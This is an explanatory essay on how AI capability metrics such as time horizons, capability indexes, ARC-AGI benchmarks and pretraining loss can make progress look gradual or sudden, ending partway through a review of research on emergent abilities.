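# Choosing AI capability metrics that track progress smoothly toward AGI

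## What a capability metric is and what it should do

A capability metric is a rule that turns an AI system's performance into a number. Developers and governments track these numbers over time to judge how fast AI is improving and when a system will need new safeguards. The number depends on both the rule and the system, so two competent groups can measure AI progress over the same years and produce very different charts.

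Two of the best-known charts differ in this way. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single estimate for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, has 126 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has 162. The best scores between those dates rise in a nearly straight line. The other chart, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, plots the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent (a system that works through many steps on its own) has a stated chance of success, such as 50%. The newsletter Understanding AI put GPT-2 at about two seconds and GPT-5 at around three hours. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, the time horizon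 doubled roughly every seven months for years, and by April 2026 it was doubling every three to four months. Plotted in hours, it stays almost flat and then rises steeply.

The two charts are consistent. When the index launched, Epoch AI noted that a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 equal about seven doublings, or a 150-fold increase. Taking the logarithm of the time horizon, which makes every doubling an equal step, straightens most of the curve. The index's own line also bends. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) regards the two charts as essentially the same graph with a transformed vertical axis, and argues that neither axis measures capability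 itself.

### From a system to a claim about it

A claim such as "AI is improving exponentially" depends on a series of choices. The evaluator first picks the AI system and the conditions it works under, then the tasks, a rule for scoring the attempts, and a scale on which to plot the scores. Finally, someone makes a claim about what the plotted number means.

The system includes the model, the software that lets it run commands and read the results, the tools it can use, and the number of tries it gets. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four metrics and found that progress sped up on three of them with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It found no speedup on the fourth, which is built from a coding test called WeirdML V2. One explanation Epoch AI offers is that WeirdML V2 allows five submissions and no outside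 tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Another is that the test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in trend reliably.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. The three metrics that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, which are convenient to train on because a computer can check the answers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. A metric built from checkable tasks will therefore tend to rise faster than ability in work that can't be checked automatically.

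Scoring rules can change how large an advance appears, even when the tasks and attempts stay the same. According to Lewis, the time horizon at 50% success more than doubled, from 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, while the time horizon at 80% success rose by about 40%.

The last step is to infer the ability people care about from the number. Lewis compares this with football. A stopwatch measures running speed almost perfectly, and faster players are generally better, but running 10% faster doesn't make a player 10% better at football. A loose link like this is good enough for ranking systems, but not for saying how much better one is than another or whether progress is speeding up.

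### AGI as the destination

Claims about how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI) draw the most attention. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, but definitions differ, partly over which people and which work. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as the standard, divides intelligence into ten domains such as reasoning and memory, and adapts tests from human psychology to each. On its scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

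They also differ on whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average allows this, and replaces it with a family of means. Each mean raises the domain scores to a power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*-th root. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as *p* falls, weak domains lower the total more. A system that scores 90% in one domain and 10% in another gets 50% at *p* = 1, 30% at *p* = 0 (the geometric mean, which the formula approaches there) and 18% at *p* = −1. The final score combines the results for all exponents from −1 to 1. *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, a post on the same method, reports that GPT-5 drops from 58% under the ordinary average to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. GPT-5's score is about twice GPT-4's under the ordinary average but more than three times GPT-4's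 under the new method, so the choice affects the apparent pace of progress as well as the distance left.

Google DeepMind published its own cognitive framework in March 2026 because, according to *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), there was a lack of empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence. For safety, AGI may not be the right milestone to watch. Pachocki points out that an AI system can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, without matching all of them.

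### How models improve, and how tests run out

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, piece by piece, across an enormous collection of documents. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI as mostly a matter of harnessing what this simple process produces. The average error of the predictions, called the pretraining loss, is a candidate metric. Post-training is everything that comes afterwards. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure makes successful behaviour more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that post-training teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. It is an input, and a better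 algorithm can get more ability out of the same amount.

Evaluators mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to find out what a finished model can do. Very weak models all score near zero and very strong ones near 100%, however much they differ in ability, and a score at either extreme seldom means complete inability or mastery. A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems all score near the top, which can happen quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of reproducing published research results. AI systems succeeded on it about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later. Models can be compared on a benchmark only while they score in the middle of its range. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many benchmarks into one scale mainly because that period is short.

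The usual mathematical model of floor and ceiling is the logistic curve, a flattened S. If *x* is the model's ability minus the test's difficulty, in arbitrary units, the predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

| Ability minus difficulty | Predicted score | Gain from the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3 points |
| −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points |
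| 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points |

If benchmark scores follow a logistic curve, a model whose capability improves by one unit a year would seem to stall, take off and stall again. Epoch AI uses this curve for its index. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR also fits a logistic curve for each model, relating its chance of success on a task to the logarithm of the time people need. The logistic curve is a convention that fits reasonably well, but other S-shaped curves can fit the same scores and imply somewhat different gaps between models.

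### Three meanings of "smooth"

People who ask for a smooth metric may want any of three properties.

A metric is gradual if a small improvement in the system produces a small change in the score. Pencil marks on a door frame record a child's growth gradually, whereas the height bar at a fairground ride gives the same result until the child is tall enough to ride, and then changes all at once.

A metric is predictable if its later values can be forecast from earlier ones with a known error. This is different from being smooth. A rail fare that rises every January by a published formula moves in jumps, yet a commuter can budget for it a year ahead. Outdoor temperature changes gradually from hour to hour, but nobody can forecast it accurately three weeks ahead.

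A metric is evenly spaced if equal steps in its score stand for equal steps in what it measures. Statisticians call this an interval scale, and degrees Celsius are an example. Finishing places in a race are not evenly spaced, because second place may be a tenth of a second behind first or a minute behind. Ratios also require a true zero, which Celsius lacks, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. Likewise, an evenly spaced capability score without a true zero can't show that one system is "twice as capable" as another.

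Pretraining loss shows that a metric can have one of the first two properties without the other. It changes by small amounts, but Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have underestimated the new rate by a factor of seven. The time horizon doubled fairly regularly for years, which made it useful for forecasting, but it is hard to believe that each added hour represents an equal advance. If it did, Lewis observes, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Epoch AI intends its index to be evenly spaced, so that a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies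 that the spacing comes from the assumed logistic curve and not from the data. No widely used metric has been convincingly shown to be evenly spaced, and arguments about whether AI is "really" accelerating often depend on whether the metric is.

### What else a metric needs

A capability metric should above all be relevant, because a smooth measure of something unimportant is no help. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* recommends continuous measures over pass-or-fail ones. It also warns that a proxy can mislead, because a skill that correlates with the ability of interest in people may not do so in AI. Practical usefulness can also jump while a metric rises only slightly. To the programmer Simon Willison (2026), two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, seemed only incrementally better than their predecessors, but enough to cross an "invisible capability line"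 beyond which many harder coding problems became solvable.

A metric used to set common rules for AI developers must give numbers that can be compared between them. Pretraining loss in its simplest form, the average error per token, isn't comparable because companies split text into tokens (the fragments a model reads) differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers the average error per token without making the model any better.

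Companies have reason to game a metric in both directions, raising scores to impress customers or lowering them so that a strong model appears to comply with a legal limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example of lowering a score. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its measured prediction error would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give that text zero probability. They expect auditors to catch that trick but worry about subtler ones.

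A metric that covers a wider range of difficulty costs more to build. METR hired programmers to find out how long its tasks take people, and one task took about eight hours. Harder tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check, as foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic could report only that the model's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. A metric should also give results quickly. Employment and output figures are among the most relevant measures, but they describe the economy of some months ago, as one of the experts in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* pointed out.

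No metric does well on all of these criteria. Pretraining loss changes gradually, has no ceiling like an exam's, and can be measured without hiring programmers, but it was roughly equal for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares these losses with the models' capability scores, which were 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, a gap nearly as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss excludes by design. An evaluator who chose pretraining loss over capability scores would have missed one of the largest advances of the period.

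Which faults are tolerable in a metric depends on its purpose, and in safety work that is often to give developers time to prepare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers name in advance the capabilities that would be intolerably risky without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Designing and testing those safeguards can take months. A metric that stays at zero until the capability arrives gives no warning, and a gradual one helps only if it starts to rise early enough. If a benchmark goes from 20% to saturation in fifteen months and the safeguard takes a year to prepare, the developer has to notice the rise, believe it and start work within three months to have the safeguard ready by saturation.

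## How the arithmetic of a score can create or hide a jump

When scores on a benchmark rise from 20% to saturation in fifteen months, the systems tested may have improved suddenly, or they may have improved steadily while the scoring rule made the gain look like a jump. A scoring rule can also hide progress, so that a system gets much better while its score stays at zero. Simple arithmetic shows when to expect each effect and which jumps it can't explain.

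### Tasks that need every step right

Many benchmarks give credit only for a completely correct result. One wrong digit makes the answer to a long multiplication wrong, and one bug can make a program fail its tests. Suppose a task has *L* steps and a system gets each one right independently with probability *p*. Its chance of getting every step right, and so completing the task, is *p*^*L*.

| Chance of getting one step right | Success on 5 steps | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
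|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | under 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

On 20-step tasks, improving per-step accuracy from 80% to 81% adds a third of a percentage point to the score, while improving it from 98% to 99% adds 15 points. If a system's per-step accuracy rises gradually, its score will therefore stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply. The climb comes later and is steeper for longer tasks.

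An evaluator who knows *L* can undo the effect by taking the *L*-th root of the score. For example, a score of 36% on 20-step tasks implies 95% accuracy per step. Giving credit for each correct step also works. Evaluators seldom know *L*, because real tasks aren't divided into equal steps and two systems may take different routes to the same result.

The formula also assumes that steps are independent, and they rarely are. Failures tend to cluster in the tasks that a system finds hard. Suppose a system averages 95% accuracy per step, with 99% on half of its 20-step tasks and 91% on the other half. It completes about 48% of them, not the 36% that the formula predicts. In the extreme case, a system that fails every step of one task in twenty and never errs on the rest completes 95%. Clustering therefore raises the score and makes the jump more gradual. Long tasks can have the opposite effect.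 If a system loses track of its earlier work, *p* falls from step to step, and success drops faster with length than the formula predicts.

Repair matters even more for agents, which can run a program, read the error message and try again. A system that makes a mistake at 5% of steps but fixes four out of five of them has an effective error rate of 1%. Its success on 20-step tasks rises from 36% to 82%, although it makes as many initial mistakes as before. A test of first attempts at single steps would not show this improvement, so a finer measure isn't always better.

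The jump in the final score is also real. If a customer can use only finished work, the system has gone from nearly worthless to useful. Lewis contrasts two kinds of work in which the same change in success rate has very different value. An autopilot that gives the correct control inputs 99% of the time may be no more usable than one that manages 90%, because its usefulness depends on the last fraction of a percent. A system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be transformative at almost any success rate above zero. All-or-nothing scoring is a fair way to judge whether work is ready to use, but it is poor at predicting when it will be.

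### What a score of zero rules out

A test with few tasks can hide progress even when each task has a sensible scoring rule. If a system's true success rate is *r*, its chance of failing all of *n* independent tasks is (1 − *r*)^*n*. A system with a 0.1% success rate would score zero on 100 tasks about 90% of the time.

| True success rate | Chance of scoring zero on 100 tasks | Chance of scoring zero on 1,000 tasks |
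|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 0.003% | practically none |

A system's success rate can rise a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, and the system will still have more than a one-in-three chance of scoring zero on a 100-task test. Another tenfold improvement raises its expected score to about 10%. On a chart, the ability seems to appear suddenly after a long flat line. As a rule of thumb, zero successes in *n* independent tries are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 3/*n*. For 100 tasks that is 3%, which matters a lot if someone can run the system ten thousand times and needs only one success.

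More tasks help detect a low success rate, and more tries at each task can too. With 100 tries at each of 100 tasks, a system with a 0.1% chance of success on every try would succeed about ten times. But repetition doesn't help if the system can always do one task in a thousand and never the others, because the 100 tasks would probably include none that it can do.

Scores just above zero are also hard to interpret. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, and compares results on it with results on an easier predecessor, ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's o3 scored 53% and its o1-pro scored 23.3%, a clear difference. On ARC-AGI-2, they scored 3.0% and 0.9%. Icecuber, a program from a 2020 contest, scored 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, above o1-pro, although it had done worse than o1-pro on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2* generally doesn't treat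 scores below 5% as meaningful, because they probably come from crude tricks or accidental matches. A trend fitted to them would mostly reflect noise.

### How ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 79%

A benchmark score can also rise from near zero to near 100% quickly if the tasks are all about equally hard. For example, a system might start at zero ability, gain one unit a year, and solve any task whose difficulty is below its ability. On a test with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 20, its score rises by five percentage points a year for twenty years. On a test with difficulties spread only between 9 and 11, its score stays at zero for nine years and then rises to 100% in two.

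ARC-AGI-3, the successor to those puzzle sets, is a recent case. It consists of turn-based games on a coloured grid, with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by acting. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The designers aimed for games that people could finish in about 20 minutes. A program making random moves was to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. These rules exclude very hard games and games that a player could win by luck. All the games also require the same few abilities, such as exploring and inferring a goal, so a model that lacks one of these abilities will do badly in almost every game.

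When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of four frontier models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% and the weakest 0.1%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3%, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 did best, at 79%. All these results come from the standard setup, which gives every model the same minimal software.

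The scoring rule kept the early scores especially low. The evaluators divide the number of actions a typical successful person needed on each level by the number the model needed, then square the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25% on the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level carries one fifteenth of the total score and the last carries five fifteenths. To save money, the evaluators also stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The table applies the scoring rule to invented players.

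| Levels completed, out of five | Actions used, relative to the human baseline | Score for the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times as many | 0.7% |
| 3 | twice as many | 10% |
| 5 | twice as many | 25% |
| 5 | 1.5 times as many | 44% |
| 5 | the same number | 100% |

A system can therefore score below 1% even if it slowly solves the first level of every game. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which would put much of the scale above ordinary human performance.

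Squaring probably explains little of the later rise, though. ARC Prize found a "binary-like pattern" in which a frontier model that has grasped how a game works usually plays about as efficiently as a person, whereas the designers had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games. If a model plays at human efficiency, squaring doesn't lower its score. If the pattern holds on the standard setup, most of the rise from 8% to 63% came from models solving more games and levels, which is a real gain in ability at these games.

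Part of the apparent jump came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI noticed that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising long records instead of cutting them raised the same model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. On the non-public games, a harness adapted to OpenAI's models raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, and from 17.5% to 98% with reasoning effort set to low. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% with such a harness.

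Other developers got similar results from more elaborate software. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99%. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the public games are easier than the private ones and the team reran the lower-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better score. The benchmark's designers also distrust harnesses built with particular games in mind. With one such harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another, which suggests that some of the insight came from the people who built it.

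Measuring the size of the jump requires keeping the setup fixed. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing an AGI era based on the 99.9% score. Comparing that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would credit the new model with an improvement that came partly from the software. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still very fast. Such speed is unsurprising when the tasks span a narrow range of difficulty, but that doesn't show that the underlying improvement was slow.

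### Abilities that need several parts at once

Some jumps may be real. In the 2011 post *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, the AI researchers Goertzel and Wigmore suggest that general intelligence depends on several components working together. They imagine a system with ten necessary components that performs at human level with all ten, is badly impaired with eight, and can hardly do anything with six or seven. They don't believe in a literal list of ten, and allow that there may be many routes to AGI, but they expect most of them to work this way.

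Their argument about testing also assumes what they call "tricky cognitive synergy", which means that for any particular task, someone can build a simple specialised program that beats the half-finished general system. They find this plausible because a component that has to work with many others is harder to build than one that does a single job. If they are right, a laboratory with six of the ten components would score worse on every test of partial progress than a rival with a clever special-purpose program and no prospect of reaching AGI. They concluded that developers shouldn't worry much about impressive intermediate results. Goertzel (2014) kept to this position, judging that tests for finished AGI may be fairly straightforward while metrics of partial progress remain "controversial and problematic".

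A reader of the post who worked in neuropsychological assessment described a similar difficulty with patients. Standard tests can reliably show that a brain injury has impaired someone's planning, but planning draws on several processes, and it is hard to tell which of them the injury damaged. Simpler tests that each target one process would help, though in AI, simple tests are also the easiest for special-purpose programs to pass.

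The combination argument and the all-or-nothing argument both predict a flat line followed by a steep rise, but they differ on whether failed attempts improve during the flat part. If all-or-nothing scoring causes the flat line, failed attempts contain more and more correct steps, and a rule that gives partial credit will show the improvement. If components are useless until they are all present, no marking rule will show progress in the failed attempts. Researchers can compare the two explanations by marking the same attempts under several rules, as they have done for language models. A jump that remains under every sensible rule may be real, but the ability could also have improved gradually in ways the test never sampled.

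The history of the ARC tests gives the combination argument some support. The winner of the first contest in 2020 scored about 20% with a brute-force search through hand-written operations, and *ARC-AGI-3* says that this approach dominated for the next three years. Goertzel and Wigmore predicted this kind of special-purpose success. Larger language models improved little on ARC-AGI-1 through pretraining alone, and the breakthrough came when developers added extended reasoning before the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 are similar. The model reasons well but did poorly when it couldn't remember its own reasoning, and restoring that memory tripled its score.

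The stronger form of the argument has held up less well. Goertzel and Wigmore thought special-purpose methods might beat some tests, including learning to play an arbitrary video game from experience alone, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 measures. General-purpose models now do very well on ARC-AGI-3. Their scores on the standard setup passed through 8%, 30% and 63%, whereas a strict ten-component theory would predict scores near zero followed by a jump to nearly 100%. These scores are averages over dozens of games, so they can look gradual even if a model either understands a given game or doesn't. Still, models that understood only some of the games were measurably better than their predecessors.

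Text prediction is a harder case for them. A commenter proposed the Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing text, as a measure of progress. Goertzel replied that people could game small improvements, that dramatic ones were extremely difficult, and that intermediate progress "may not be feasible". Compressing text well is mathematically the same problem as predicting it well. Language model developers have since spent years making the intermediate progress Goertzel doubted, and their systems became useful long before they were complete.

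A milder claim remains, that components are worth more together than apart. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a contest entry that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with an openly available model on limited hardware, crediting many complementary choices in design, training and operation rather than any single component. When many parts each help, the score would normally climb steeply but with visible intermediate stages, which is easier to monitor than a sudden jump. A new component can still bring a sudden gain if the others are already in place, and an evaluator who has only watched the total score may be unable to tell that they are.

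### The units on the vertical axis

Even if nothing sudden happens, every test is large and every system works under the same conditions, the shape of progress still depends on the units. The table uses the formula *p*^*L* from above to track an imaginary system whose per-step error rate halves every year.

| Year | Accuracy per step | Success on 20-step tasks | Length of task it completes half the time |
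|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1% | 3 steps |
| 2 | 90% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 3 | 95% | 36% | 14 steps |
| 4 | 97.5% | 60% | 27 steps |
| 5 | 98.75% | 78% | 55 steps |

The same system's progress follows a different curve on each of four measures, all of them correct. Accuracy per step rises more and more slowly, with each year's gain half of the last. Success on 20-step tasks rises faster at first and then more slowly. The length of task the system can complete grows exponentially, roughly doubling every year, and the logarithm of that length rises in an almost straight line.

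Whether a score shows the true shape of progress depends on what kind of scale it uses. An ordinal scale conveys only order, so the labels 1, 2 and 3 are as good as 1, 10 and 500. Calling progress linear or accelerating means comparing the gaps between scores, which requires at least an interval scale. Saying that capability grows by a fixed percentage each year requires a ratio scale, which is an interval scale with a true zero.

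Lewis argues that no existing metric of AI capability has a justified interval scale. He distinguishes the link between a score and what the test measures from the link between what the test measures and what people care about. The second link can be loose, as it is between running speed and football. Gaps between scores are meaningful only if both links are tight. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, nobody would conclude that the first is 50% better at maths.

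More sophisticated statistics strengthen only the first link. In chess and other contests, analysts can rate players on a ratio scale, where doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any opponent. They can also treat test questions as opponents. A model that gets 50% has odds of 1 to 1 and a model that gets 33% has odds of 1 to 2, so the better model is twice as strong at answering those questions. Lewis sees no reason why that should mean it is twice as good at mathematics. Chess ability is almost entirely the ability to win, but even there the method gives odd results. The best chess programs practically never lose to people, so their odds of winning are nearly infinite, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess. Lewis makes more specific criticisms of capability indexes and time horizons, but this general objection would apply even to a metric with none of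 their technical faults.

The best reply is that a scale's predictions can justify its spacing. Temperature once had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers made with them disagree between the fixed points, and early physicists had no independent way to tell which was right. They improved theory and instruments together until they had a scale on which the laws of heat took a simple form. Lewis cites this history as a hope for AI but doubts that it will repeat itself soon. AI has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water, and people design benchmarks around the models they want to compare.

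A scale on which simple forecasts keep succeeding is better for planning than one on which they fail, even if nobody can say what its equal steps measure. In the table, someone in year 3 who extends the last year's gain in task length as a straight line will expect the system to reach 55-step tasks in year 9. Someone who extends the gain in the logarithm of task length instead will correctly expect it in year 5.

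Prediction can also justify the spacing of a scale, but only for a stated purpose. A customer who pays a fixed price for each finished 20-step job has good reason to treat the success rate as a ratio scale, because doubling the rate doubles the finished work. An editor who corrects every wrong step would count errors instead, and would see the workload halve each year. Both can say exactly how much better the system has become for them. Lewis's objection still applies to anyone who treats either answer as a measure of capability in general, but a developer deciding when to start work on a safeguard doesn't need such a measure. The developer needs to know which score corresponds to the dangerous ability and how soon a system will reach that score. In the example, a forecast on the wrong scale would be four years late.

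## Experiments that rescore the same language models

Researchers began to rescore language models' answers under several rules after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, and called them emergent. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), when scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, but some trained with 30 to 50 times as many did clearly better.

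Flat performance curves had already misled experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the reason. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the redesign they had suggested. Wei and colleagues warned that risks could emerge the same way abilities do.

### Putting a number on suddenness

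Many of their cases came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. Its developers had proposed two measures of how a score changes with model size. Both start from the gap between the best and worst scores in a family of models, made negative if the worst score belongs to a larger model than the best. "Linearity" divides this gap by the root mean square of the changes in score between neighbouring model sizes. "Breakthroughness" replaces the mean with the median, so one huge change hardly affects the divisor. The table applies both measures to invented scores.

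| Scores of five models, smallest to largest | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 25, 40, 55, 70 | 4 | 4 |
| 10, 11, 12, 13, 70 | 2.1 | 60 |
| 20.0, 20.1, 20.0, 20.1, 23.0 | 2.1 | 30 |

The formulas distinguish a steady rise from a sudden one, but they also give high breakthroughness to the last row, where the score barely changes. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports that the two measures weren't enough to identify trends, so it also uses a manual check of the curves.

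Wei and colleagues suspected that scoring rules explained part of the pattern, and tested this on LaMDA. On six BIG-bench tasks, they measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answer. This probability rose with model size even among models that scored at chance, so the models were improving while their scores stayed flat. Wei and colleagues then rescored three tasks that require written answers, using measures that give partial credit for resembling the correct text. The sudden rises remained, so they concluded that all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation.

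### Changing the score and keeping the answers

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule might explain much more. They assumed that a model's chance of getting each token right improves smoothly with size. Exact match requires every token to be correct, so these chances multiply, and on long answers the score stays near zero until it climbs steeply at larger sizes. Multiple-choice grading also distorts the smooth improvement, because the score changes only when the correct option overtakes the others. A small test adds to the distortion, because a model that rarely succeeds can score zero on it.

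"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested three predictions on the four GPT-3 models then available to the public, which had between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The first prediction was that scoring the same answers with a different metric would remove the sudden jump in performance. The paper replaced exact match with token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or substitute to correct the answer. If each digit is a token and the right answer is 12345, then 12645 scores zero under exact match but is only one edit away. On answers of four or five digits, performance rose sharply with model size under exact match but improved steadily under edit distance.

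The second prediction was that a larger test would reveal occasional successes by small models. It did, and every model beat chance even under exact match. The third prediction, which also held, was that longer answers would reduce exact-match accuracy geometrically but increase edit distance roughly in proportion to length.

The result from the larger test is more convincing than the smooth edit-distance curve because it removes the apparent zeros without changing the scoring rule. The curve has only four points, and the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, so a sudden change between those two sizes would not show.

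For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues relied on published BIG-bench results. They used breakthroughness as a first screen and found possible emergence under at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics. In a hand-labelled list of cases, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways, so this share doesn't simply reflect a lack of other metrics.

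The researchers took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and rescored its recorded outputs with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options. On a yes-or-no question, it is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer. If that probability goes from 49% to 51%, the multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score only improves from 0.26 to 0.24.

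"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes jumps created on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported emergence. The average error of networks that compressed and reconstructed photographs fell smoothly as the networks grew. Counting only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff made the ability to reconstruct images seem to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they had to get every image in a short sequence right. A scoring rule can therefore create a jump by itself, but these experiments don't prove that scoring rules created every jump in language models.

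The partial-credit results of Wei and colleagues seem to contradict this account. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that two of the partial-credit measures, BLEU and ROUGE, are themselves sharp. BLEU compares runs of one, two, three and four words with a reference text and takes the geometric mean of the match rates, so the score is zero if any rate is zero. A three-word answer identical to the reference can score zero because it contains no run of four words. In simulations, both measures fell steeply when the error rate per token rose slightly.

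The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities are probably mirages, and it says that language models may still have emergent abilities. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, went further, describing the work under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

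### A turning point that remains under three metrics

The best counter-evidence comes from models trained for the purpose. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted the models' scores on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they were small and trained on a lot of text or large and trained on less.

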